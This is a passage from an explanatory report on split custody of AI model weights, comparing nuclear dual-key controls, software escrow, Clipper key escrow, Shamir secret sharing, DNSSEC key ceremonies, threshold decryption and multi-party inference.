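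The two governments therefore had the warheads fitted. Twigge and Scott date the decision to May 1960, but the Pentagon's history gives 1959. American law required the United States to keep custody of its warheads, and an official warned the US Secretary of State that the arrangement strained the meaning of "custody". If holding one of two keys amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim it too. The Pentagon's historians wrote that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

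The American key was less secure than it looked. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on its keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find faults rather than exploit them.

The two vetoes were also unequal in practice. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch, but they do not rule out that a British crew could have armed its missiles during a crisis. Holding the same number of keys does not protect both sides equally if one side supplies nearly all the staff.

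The American veto did not cover preparations either. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of RAF Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 missiles to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. US officers at the bases would have known, but they could use their key only to block the last step.

### Coded locks on weapons in allied hands

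By 1960 other NATO allies also had American weapons ready for use. Some squadrons kept two aircraft able to take off within 15 minutes, and the bombs might already be aboard. The United States kept custody in the sense that taking a weapon without permission would require "an act of force" against its custodian. The rule set no minimum for that force, so a single guard beside an allied aircraft might satisfy it.

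Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, accepted that a US custodian might keep control while an armed allied aircraft was on the ground, but not after it took off. After committee members toured Europe in late 1960, they reported serious doubts that the alert arrangements were legal. They recommended coded locks, known as permissive action links, for all American weapons in NATO Europe.

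Kennedy ordered the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), for weapons assigned to US as well as allied forces under NATO. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the equipment. Bombs and longer-range missiles would have an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a removable part the bomb needed to work. For short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, the plugs would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner put the cost of the full programme at $23.4 million and expected it to take until August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the work its highest priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest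 National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

The locks let an ally keep a weapon on its own aircraft, at its own base, without being able to use it until a distant American headquarters released the code. The ally also had a veto, because its pilots could refuse to fly, but the United States had plenty of other weapons and aircraft.

The locks also made it easier to trade control for speed. With Thor, the United States had to choose between storing the warheads separately and fitting them in advance, and reversing that choice would have meant moving warheads around England. The number that opened a lock could be sent by radio. Wiesner pointed out that headquarters could send it to the US custodian with an allied unit if circumstances demanded. The weapon would then be as ready as an unlocked one, but the old weakness would return, because anyone who overpowered or persuaded that custodian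 could get the number.

Wiesner wrote in his memo that the locks would probably be decisive against one mentally disturbed person, and would deter troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis. They could not fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group or a foreign power, because skilled engineers might find a way around the lock given enough time. The locks would therefore mainly delay an ally planning to steal a weapon. Wiesner thought that only a weapon able to destroy itself when someone tampered with it would solve this problem.

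*Guarding the guardians*, a scholarly history of US nuclear custody, describes a broader move from "assertive" civilian control towards "delegative" control, followed by a partial return. The locks were part of that return because they gave civilians a technical means of stopping the people who held the weapons from using them, although civilians did not regain custody.

### Locked bombs and encrypted weights

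A cloud host that stores encrypted weights without the key is in much the same position as an ally holding a bomb locked by a permissive action link. Encryption is the better lock in one respect, because the link was attached to a working weapon and an expert might get past it, whereas encrypted weights are unusable until they are decrypted. A host that cannot break the encryption therefore has to obtain the key.

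The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI weights fails once both sides agree to unlock them, because unlocked weights can be copied. If the United States sent the unlock code and then changed its mind, its custodian could still count the weapons and try to take them back. The 1956 transfer agreement could likewise require the military to return weapons after an emergency. But a host that decrypts the model on an ordinary server could save a readable copy within hours, and returning or deleting the key afterwards would not affect that copy.

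A launch key also gives its holder a veto over each launch. An American officer who agreed to fire one Thor missile could still refuse to fire the next. But a developer that helps decrypt its weights once, in a place where the host can save the result, has no veto over what the host does with them later. Split custody of weights therefore depends on controlling where decryption happens as well as who consents to it. Releasing keys only to approved hardware is meant to control where it happens.

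Fear of exposure would also restrain an organisation hosting AI weights less than it restrained an ally hosting American bombs. To take a bomb, the ally would have had to confront an American soldier and break an international agreement, and both governments would have known within hours. An administrator can copy a file of weights without confronting anyone.

The changes that weakened nuclear custody have close equivalents in a data centre, where each would look like a sensible way to save time or money.

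| Change to nuclear custody | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Base commanders became the AEC's custodians | The host's staff look after the developer's part of the key |
| Military commanders could declare the emergency that released the weapons | The customer can declare the emergency that releases the key |
| AEC custodians received orders over military networks | The developer's approvals pass through software that the host controls |
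| Crews fitted warheads before they were needed | The host keeps the full key loaded so that it can restart quickly |

Each organisation would need its own staff, who cannot take orders from the others, and its own way of checking a request. The two-channel code word of 1960 is a good precedent for such a check. Before supplying anything, a developer's key holder could confirm an agency's request through a contact that the host does not control.

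Fast access is easier to allow safely for weights than for bombs. Any step that let crews use a bomb faster also gave them less time to stop a mistaken or unauthorised use, so the AEC could not offer the military faster use without adding to that risk. With weights, the three organisations can separate an urgent restart from an export, as a developer can with an emergency account for its own engineers. They could agree in advance to automatic restarts on hardware that cannot release the weights, and still require a day's notice and everyone's consent for an export.

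## Software escrow and release by a third party

The Atomic Energy Commission had power because it could refuse to hand over weapons. Software escrow addresses the opposite concern, that a supplier will stop maintaining software a business depends on and nobody else will be able to maintain it. The supplier gives an independent agent the materials a replacement team would need, and the agent must release them to the customer if the supplier fails in certain ways.

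The deposit is usually source code, the form of a program that programmers can read and change. Most customers receive only a finished program, which they can run but can't easily repair.

Two-person integrity limits access to existing copies of a secret, whereas escrow gives an additional copy to another organisation so that the customer can carry on without the supplier.

### One agreement from deposit to release

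Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) received a standard escrow contract, still unsigned, with the papers for a state licence of video gaming software. The contract came from Iron Mountain, then a large escrow agent, and its three parties are the supplier, the customer and the agent.

The supplier sends the agent at least one copy of the material and a form describing it. If any of the material is encrypted, the supplier must also deposit the decryption keys. The agent visually checks the package against the description and puts it in a vault, but takes no responsibility for whether the contents are complete or usable. The customer must track whether deposits arrive. For $450 a year, the agent will remind the supplier at least twice a year to send an update.

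A separate contract between supplier and customer sets how often updates are due. Baldia's guide for lawyers, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, says customers typically want a new deposit with every release, or at regular intervals, such as every 60 days, while the software is in development.

The agent charges extra for testing. It charges $2,750 to confirm that it can read the files and to list them, and $5,250 to work out what someone would need to rebuild the product. For a negotiated price, it will build the program from the source code, compare the result with the program the customer uses, or install it and run tests.

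The customer can ask for the deposit on four grounds: a breach of contract that forces it to take over the supplier's work, the supplier's failure to operate as a normal business, the appointment of a receiver or similar official over the supplier's assets, or bankruptcy. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent notifies the supplier within five business days.
2. The supplier has 20 business days to state in writing that the problem never occurred or that it has fixed it.
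3. If the supplier does not reply in time, the agent releases the deposit.
4. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree, the supplier backs down, or an arbitrator or court decides.

The escrow agent does not investigate who is right in a dispute. One authorised person at the supplier can order a release at any time. These rules suit a customer whose supplier has collapsed, but they are dangerous for weights, because a copy would be released if one manager were corrupt or if letters went unanswered for a month.

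After release, the customer must keep the material confidential and may use it only to keep receiving the benefits of the original contract. The escrow agreement then ends, so the agent does not check whether the customer complies.

### Deposits that do not work

Many escrow deposits would be of little use to the customer. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76% of the deposits the company analysed were incomplete, and that 38% of those it verified had no configuration or build instructions. For 92% of the deposits it examined, testers needed more information from the developer before they could build the program. A customer might be unable to get that information if the developer had gone out of business.

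These figures are undated and come from a company that sells the tests. Customers may also buy tests mainly when they already have doubts about a deposit, so the failure rate among all deposits could be lower. But if no one tests a deposit, large gaps in it can go unnoticed for years.

SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, an article for technology lawyers, partly blames customers who treat escrow agreements as a rigid set of standard terms.

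### Disputes and bankruptcy

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) described release conditions as often the most contentious point in escrow negotiations. *Please Release my Escrow* (2021), by the escrow agent Escode, says that almost all the agreements Escode receives for legal review include changes to these conditions. Customers may want a release if the supplier lays off key staff, drops the product or changes owner. Suppliers want to limit releases to serious breaches, and Baldia says they usually get 30 days to fix a breach.

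Little is public about how often suppliers contest a release, probably in part because disputes can go to private arbitration. Baldia attributes many disputes to gaps in the agreement, such as not specifying what the supplier must deposit or exactly which events trigger a release. The Louisiana form limits briefs to ten pages and the hearing to two days, so arbitration would be fairly quick once it began. But the form sets no deadline for a decision, and the customer would not have the deposit while waiting for one.

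A bankrupt American company can generally abandon contracts it no longer wants to perform, which might include a software licence. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its rights to the licensed intellectual property as it stood when the case began, provided it keeps paying royalties. This protection extends to agreements that supplement the licence, and the Louisiana form cites the section to make clear that the escrow agreement is one. The customer cannot make the bankrupt supplier maintain the software, so it still needs a deposit that can be used to maintain it.

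A government customer that only sends requests to a model through an API may have no licence to the weights, and section 365(n) would then give it no rights to keep. To be protected, it would need a contract that grants a licence from the start, even if it could not use the licence until the weights were released.

### How Clipper divided a key between two agencies

Ordinary escrow gives one agent the whole deposit. In April 1993 the US government proposed a system with two agents, neither of which could use its part alone. The system centred on the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies decrypt them during a lawful wiretap.

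Each Clipper chip had its own 80-bit key. According to Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today*, a computer split each key into two parts that could be combined to recover it. Smid managed the key escrow programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. NIST, in the Department of Commerce, held one part of each key, and a division of the Treasury held the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) states that having one part made decryption no easier than having neither.

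An officer from each agency had to be in the secure room while technicians programmed the chips. If either officer stepped out, everyone had to leave, and it took both officers to reopen the room. The computer encrypted the parts of the split key with a second key that depended on numbers from both agencies. Each agency took away four copies of its encrypted parts on floppy disks and stored them at two sites, in safes that took two people to open.

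To decrypt a call, investigators used special equipment to read the chip's serial number from data sent with the call. They sent the number to both agencies, with details of the wiretap's legal authority and duration, and a government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each agency then carried disks containing the agency's part of the key to the monitoring site and loaded them into a machine that joined the parts without displaying the key. Investigators had to erase the key from the machine by the time the wiretap's authorisation ended. The designers hoped that an automated version would eventually take no more than two hours, but by September 1994 the agencies had not released any keys for real investigations.

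This arrangement protected well against one dishonest official or a burglary at one agency. It protected much less against the government as a whole, because both agencies were in the executive branch and answered to the President, as the Atomic Energy Commission and the military had. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) also stated that a breach of the release procedures would not be grounds for excluding evidence from a lawful wiretap.

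Clipper users also had no say in the rules under which the government held their keys. They could read the published procedures, but would not know at the time that investigators had obtained the keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that in conventional escrow, the parties can see all the terms, and the agent is disinterested and legally liable for its mistakes.

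The split also came too late to protect the key completely, because the whole key existed on the programming computer before the two agencies received their parts. Anyone who secretly copied it there would not have needed the agencies' parts. A program erased the keys after each session, and the officers locked the computer's hard disks in a safe. A developer that splits the key to its own weights has the same problem, since the whole key exists before the split and could be copied then.

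### What ended Clipper

When the government adopted the standard in February 1994, NIST (1994) recorded that 7 federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals had complained that the proposal left out details of the escrow system.

The best-known technical flaw was a weak check in the chip and did not involve the two agencies. Every call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked this block before decrypting, but the check used a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls testing a related device while working at AT&T and finding that he could try random blocks until one passed. The other device would accept the block and the encryption would work normally, but investigators would get nothing useful from the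 block.

Denning and Smid put the average search at about 42 minutes, too slow for a live phone call but feasible for email. They said production devices would pause or lock up after too many failed attempts. NIST replied that government researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it because exploiting it took substantial time and effort.

Blaze's trick let users send something that looked like a proper deposit but was worthless. It did not help anyone rebuild a key, so the split between the agencies stayed intact. An AI developer could likewise deposit a key part that has the right length but cannot be used to decrypt the model.

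Blaze doubts that the programme would have succeeded even with a better design. The store of keys was an attractive target, and the chip added cost just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. Using the system was also voluntary. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 secure phone units of the relevant type, according to the National Research Council, and some of those had no Clipper chip.

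Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that the decisive objection to key escrow was industry's warning that it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. They base this partly on interviews with people involved, but only about a fifth of the 55 they approached agreed to talk. The government had given up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

### What to deposit for a model

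In the earlier example, the government customer relies on a 5.6-terabyte model and wants to keep using it if the developer fails. The developer could deposit the weights, part of the key, or the means of keeping an existing installation running.

Depositing the weights is the option closest to ordinary escrow, but it is the worst for custody. Under terms like Louisiana's, the agent would receive the decryption key with the encrypted file and could copy the model without anyone else's involvement. It could also make further copies to perform its services and bring in subcontractors for testing. If a court ordered the agent to hand over the deposit, it could comply after notifying the other parties, or without notifying them if the law forbade notice. The form limits the agent's liability in most cases to a year's fees, and the basic annual fees are $2,000, while the model might have cost hundreds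 of millions of dollars to train.

The customer gets most of the benefit from the deposit, while the developer and the public bear most of the risk of a leak. The customer may therefore ask for a full deposit even when a less dangerous one would meet its needs.

With a key share, the customer stores an encrypted copy of the model and one part of the key, and the agent holds the other part, so neither can read the weights alone. On release, the agent gives its part to the customer. The agent never has the model, so a burglar would get nothing useful from its vault. However, the customer still has an extra encrypted copy, and combining the key parts on an ordinary computer would leave the customer with a readable copy.

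In the third option, the model already runs at the cloud host, and the developer deposits the instructions, settings and login details someone else would need to restart the service and pay the bills. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, a contract for software that runs in the cloud, covers access credentials as well as source code. For weights, the credentials should permit only a restart, like the developer's emergency account, because depositing an ordinary administrator's password would be little safer than depositing the weights.

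| Deposit | Could the agent copy the weights alone? | What the customer gets on release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and decryption key | Yes | A complete copy | Adds a usable copy before anything has gone wrong |
| One part of the key | No | The means to decrypt a copy it already stores | The customer may be able to keep the readable weights |
| Instructions and limited credentials | No, if they do not permit export | Continued service at the host | Fails if the host shuts down or refuses to cooperate |

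If an agency's supplier goes bankrupt, the agency will still need to use the model the following week, and it can do that on the existing installation without another copy of the weights. Over several years, it might also need to repair the model, retrain it, or move it to another host. Those tasks could go through the slower export procedure.

### Testing a deposited model

An escrow agent's usual tests all have equivalents for a model, but the thorough ones require someone to decrypt the model. If the file is encrypted, a matching hash does not show that the deposited key decrypts the file or that the file contains the promised model.

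For the weights to be useful, the deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model, the tool that converts text into the units it processes, the settings for spreading it across many chips, and any separate filters that block dangerous requests. An inventory could find missing items, but only a trial run would show whether the parts work together. Holding this model would take at least 30 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed to answer requests. Few escrow agents are likely to have such equipment.

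The tester would then send the same questions to the deposited model and the developer's live service, with random variation switched off. Small numerical differences between machines can still change some answers, so the tester would need to agree on a tolerance in advance. The questions should stay secret until the test. Otherwise, the developer could prepare a cheaper model that answered them well. A final test would measure whether the installation could handle the agency's normal workload.

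Every test on ordinary machines creates a readable copy of the weights, and each new version of the model needs another test. The safest place for the test is therefore the installation that the customer would take over. The escrow agent's staff could restart it using only the deposited instructions, while the developer's engineers watched without helping. The first attempt would probably fail, since 92% of the deposits Iron Mountain examined needed help from the developer. If the hardware prevented anyone from extracting the weights, the testers would see only the model's answers.

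### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

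Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique it had reviewed exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the export controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says this followed security commitments from Anthropic and that access was due to start returning on 1 July.

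A customer with an escrow agreement like Louisiana's would probably have received nothing from escrow, because Anthropic was not bankrupt or in receivership and was still serving customers with other models. The customer might have claimed a breach of contract, but Louisiana's form excuses failures caused by events outside a party's reasonable control, and Anthropic could have argued that a government order was such an event. Some of the broader agreements that Baldia describes allow release when a supplier discontinues a product, but Anthropic would have replied that it was trying to restore this one.

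The procedure was also too slow. Even if the agent had notified Anthropic on the day of the order, the 20 business days allowed for a reply would have run into July, by which time access was returning.

Export law would have been another obstacle. The form requires a customer requesting export-controlled material to certify that the release would be lawful, which a foreign customer could hardly have done. It also suspends the agent's duties if a new law or regulation makes them illegal. Releasing the weights would have defeated the order's purpose as well, since anyone who had them could try to remove the safeguards that the government already thought too weak.

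A US agency with only American staff would have lost access to the models along with everyone else, even though, by Anthropic's account, the order did not forbid Americans to use them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A separate installation for the agency that already had such controls might have been able to stay open.

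An escrow agreement could cover this case by making release depend on loss of service, whatever the cause. If the model had been unavailable for 24 hours and the agency could still lawfully use it, the escrow agent would release the restart credentials for the agency's installation, without moving the weights. If the order had covered the agency too, the escrow agent would have had to refuse.

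## Dividing a key, or the weights themselves, into shares

An escrow agent with one part of a key cannot read the weights if that part alone reveals nothing about the key. Cryptographers have known for decades how to divide a key this way. Protecting the weights is harder once someone recombines the parts, because a model normally has to be decrypted somewhere to run.

### Envelope encryption

Dividing a key is much easier than dividing 5.6 terabytes of weights. A developer can encrypt the weights with a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and then encrypt the data key with another key, here called the wrapping key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this envelope encryption. The encrypted data key can be stored with the encrypted weights, since neither is any use without the wrapping key. If the developer adds more layers of keys, the one to divide is the top key, which AWS notes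 must stay unencrypted so that the rest can be decrypted.

Envelope encryption also makes it quick to change who has access. Re-encrypting the data key takes a fraction of a second, whereas re-encrypting the whole model at one gigabyte per second would take about 93 minutes. As AWS points out, the owner can also encrypt one data key under several wrapping keys, for instance one for the host and one for the agency.

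Changing the wrapping key does not protect the weights from someone who has already saved the data key. If someone may have saved it, the custodians would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old one.

### Cutting a key in half

Giving each of two people half of a key's digits, the obvious way to divide it, makes the key easier to guess for anyone who gets one half. Half of one of Clipper's 80-bit keys would have left 40 unknown bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities, which a computer testing a billion a second could try in 18 minutes. Half of a modern 256-bit key leaves 128 unknown bits, far too many to search. But if eight people each had 32 bits, seven of them together could find the missing piece in seconds.

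A true split uses exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. To split the key 1011, a computer picks a random string, say 0110, as one part. The other part is the XOR of the key and the random string, which is 1101. Applying XOR to the two parts gives 1011 again.

Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. If someone holds only the part 1101, all 16 possible four-bit keys remain equally plausible, because each corresponds to exactly one random string and all the strings were equally likely. Each part is as long as the key itself. The method extends to more holders by adding more random strings, but recovering the key always requires every part, so the key can't be recovered if one is lost.

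### Shamir's threshold scheme

A group of three may want any two members to be able to recover a key, so that the group can still recover it if one member is absent or loses a share. Physical locks are a poor way to do this. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

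In Shamir's alternative, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two holders can work out the line and read off the secret, but one holder cannot, because many lines pass through any single point.

Here is a 2-of-3 example in arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The secret is 11, and a computer picks a random slope of 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The three shares are:

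- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Suppose the first and third holders meet. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value changes by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 16 − 5 = 11, the secret.

The first holder learns nothing about the secret from the share of 16 alone. The secret could be 11 with a slope of 5, 3 with a slope of 13, or 0 with a slope of 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick each slope. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, a first share of 16 would show that the secret was below 16. Real systems use a prime much larger than 17 or split the key in small blocks.

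For a threshold of three, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients.

The holders can also get new shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 2, the shares become 13, 15 and 0. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 16, with the third holder's new share, 0, would calculate the wrong secret, 7. Regular changes therefore stop a thief from finding the secret by stealing shares one at a time over several years. The holders must destroy the old shares, though, because any two of them still give the secret, 11.

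The basic scheme does not protect against a holder who lies. If the third holder submits 10 instead of 9, the calculation gives 2, and decryption fails without showing who was at fault. Verifiable secret sharing adds a way to check shares, which would also help an escrow agent confirm that the key part it received is genuine.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but increases the chance that too few holders will be available. The table assumes that each holder is available 95% of the time and, separately, has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and that holders are independent of one another. Both figures are illustrative.

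| Threshold | Enough holders available | Equivalent days a year without access | Enough holders corrupt to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 90.3% | 36 | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 52 | 0.0001% |

The 2-of-3 scheme is probably a good compromise for three employees of one company. It is less suitable for a developer, a host and an agency with one share each, because any two of them can act without the third. The host and the agency could decrypt the model against the developer's wishes, or the developer and the host could decrypt a version that the agency had tuned on secret material. Shamir saw the choice of threshold as a matter of power as well as reliability, because it determines how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to block it.

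A 3-of-3 scheme gives every organisation a veto. The scheme is more reliable if each organisation splits its own share among three officers, any two of whom can recover it. Each organisation can then respond 99.3% of the time, and all three can respond 97.8% of the time, compared with 85.7% if each relied on one officer. This helps when an officer is ill or loses a share, but not when an organisation refuses to cooperate or goes out of business.

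Shamir also suggested giving important people more shares. In his example, a cheque can be signed with a threshold of three shares, and the company president holds three, so the president can sign alone. For weights, no one person should hold enough shares to reach the threshold.

### The internet's root key

One of the best-documented keys under shared control protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let software detect whether someone has altered an answer in transit. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025) describes a chain of trust that begins at the root zone, the top level of the system. PTI runs the root key signing key under an agreement with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. This key signs a second key, which the company Verisign manages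 and uses to sign the root zone.

The root key is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Ondřej Filip, one of the volunteers who help control it, says the modules are at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Four ceremonies a year alternate between the sites, and staff film each one. The equipment and credentials are kept in safes, in a room separate from the ceremony room.

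According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, two safe controllers open the safes, one holding the modules and the other the credentials that activate them. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, who come from the internet's technical community and are not PTI staff. A module works only after three officers have activated their smart cards. It can then sign Verisign's keys for the coming months. Four officers attended the 57th ceremony, one more than the minimum, according to an officer's account published by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean.

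Another seven volunteers hold shares for recovering the key in a disaster. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* puts the recovery threshold at five of the seven. A higher threshold than for routine signing makes sense because recovery is rare and could put the key on new equipment, whereas a routine ceremony uses it only inside an existing module. Any three of the seven officers are enough for a routine signing, so it would take five to block a signing, while three share holders could block a recovery.

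A similar ceremony could work for rare operations on weights, such as an export or the recovery of a lost wrapping key, but it would be far too slow for servers that restart every day. The root key is also easier to protect than weights, because it stays in the module and produces signatures, which are meant to be public. Unlocking a model produces the readable weights that the holders want to protect.

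### When the shares meet

Shamir's example of a threshold scheme was a machine for signing company cheques. Three executives insert cards with their shares, and the machine rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir wrote that the machine contains no secrets and so needs no protection against inspection, which is true between signings. But someone who has altered the machine can make it save the key the next time three honest executives use it, and can then sign cheques without them.

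The same attack would work on a machine that rebuilds the wrapping key for a model. The size of the weights, 5.6 terabytes, gives them some protection, but a hidden program would need to save only the 32-byte key, which someone could send out in a text message or carry out on a slip of paper.

The holders can reduce this risk by using a machine with no network connection and checking its software before each ceremony, or by combining the shares only inside an HSM. They still have to trust whoever built and maintains the machine. If the host owns it, the host may get the whole key the first time the other parties agree to use their shares.

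### Threshold decryption

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder uses a share to compute a partial result, and the partial results together decrypt the message.

In a toy example modulo 23, suppose the data key is 10. To encrypt it, the developer multiplies it by a mask, 12, which gives 120, and keeps the remainder after division by 23, which is 5. The developer stores the 5 with a clue, 8. Raising the clue to the power of the secret wrapping key, 7, gives the mask, because 8⁷ leaves a remainder of 12.

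One holder has the share 3 and the other has 4, which add to 7. The first computes 8³ modulo 23, which is 6, and the second computes 8⁴ modulo 23, which is 2. Multiplying these partial results gives the mask, 12. Dividing 5 by 12 modulo 23 recovers the data key, 10. Neither holder revealed a share, and the number 7 never appeared on any machine. With numbers of realistic size, an ordinary computer could not recover a share from a partial result.

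NIST is collecting methods of this kind. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requests systems that sign, encrypt, decrypt or generate keys while the secret key stays divided. The results must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary method. A developer could therefore encrypt a data key with standard software and leave the holders to decrypt it jointly. Submissions must also include a security proof that covers participants who break the rules.

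By October 2026, NIST had received 60 preview papers in three rounds. Most concern signatures, but several cover decryption, including methods meant to resist quantum computers. The teams still have to submit full specifications and working code for public analysis. NIST plans to publish a report on what it learns but has not promised a standard, so a developer who wanted threshold decryption now would have to choose a method without a standard.

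Another weakness in the examples so far is that one computer holds the whole key before it hands out the shares, as the programming computer did for Clipper. Generating the key jointly would fix this. Brandão and Peralta also asked for methods in which each party creates its own share and the whole key never exists.

Threshold decryption protects the wrapping key but does not keep the weights divided. Its output is the data key, and whoever receives that key can decrypt the entire model. After that, the holders of the key shares can block access only to later versions, which have different data keys.

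Two of the teams on NIST's list propose threshold versions of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. In principle, the holders could use such a version to decrypt the weight file itself, so that even the data key never existed in one place. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the model's weights fill 350 billion blocks. At an assumed million blocks a second, decryption would take four days. The weights would still end up whole on the receiving machine, so the parties would also need either hardware that keeps its operator from reading the weights or a way to run the model without putting them together.

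### Running a model on shares of its weights

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. For split custody, each party would hold a share of every weight, and the model would run on the shares.

Suppose one weight is 11, and two hosts have the shares 4 and 7, again modulo 17. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, one host computes 4 × 3 = 12 and the other computes 7 × 3 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The two results add up to 16, the same as 11 × 3 = 33 modulo 17. The hosts carry their separate results into the next step and combine only the model's final answer, because anyone who knew the input and saw this sum could work out the weight.

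Adding and multiplying by a known number are quick because each host can do them alone. If the input is secret as well as the weights, the hosts have to exchange messages to multiply. A language model also has steps that no host can do separately on its share, such as comparing numbers or computing exponentials. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that these steps are a small part of the work on ordinary computers but most of the work in multi-party computation (MPC).

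The shares take up a lot of space. *Mosformer*, a 2025 paper by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, says that earlier systems typically use 64-bit numbers, or eight bytes for each weight. One share of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model would then take 22.4 terabytes, four times the size of the original file. Some three-party systems split each weight into three pieces and give every party two of them, which doubles the storage each party needs. Any two parties then have all three pieces between them, so these systems have the same custody problem as a 2-of-3 key.

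Much of the research aims instead to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. *SecMoE* (2026) notes that in current two-party systems the server computes with its own weights in readable form. The customer learns nothing about them, but the server's operator could copy them at any time. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) divides the prompt between two servers and treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) handles a 70-billion-parameter model, but only one whose weights anyone can download. A buyer should therefore check whether a product described as "private inference" protects the weights or only the prompts.

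### The speed of multi-party inference

MPC is still far too slow for a large language model. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, among three parties in just under five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) reports that an existing MPC system took 429 seconds to process a 512-token input with Llama2-7B, and that a new method nearly halved that time. The existing system took 170 seconds for a 64-token input, which takes less than a second without MPC.

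The table combines these results with others that Das and colleagues compiled. "Honest but curious" parties follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the data they see.

| System | Model size | Time | Security assumption | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma (2025) | 7 billion | Under 5 minutes per token | Three honest-but-curious parties that do not pool their shares | Local network at 20 gigabits per second |
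| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | About 14 minutes per token | Two honest-but-curious parties | Ordinary processors, with all steps counted |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion | 38 seconds per pass | Two honest-but-curious parties and a trusted dealer | Excludes preparing and sending 419 gigabytes of one-time keys |
| Zhao and Fang (2026) | 7 billion | Over 3.5 minutes for a 512-token input | Two honest-but-curious parties and a trusted dealer | Provider keeps the weights and user keeps the prompt |

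The dealer is an outside party that prepares random numbers for the other two. This speeds up the calculation, but the dealer is one more organisation that everyone has to trust.

These times are not a fair ranking. Das and colleagues compared 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had published results under matching conditions. Reported times can also differ widely for a single system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives BumbleBee's time as about 8 minutes per token, not 14.

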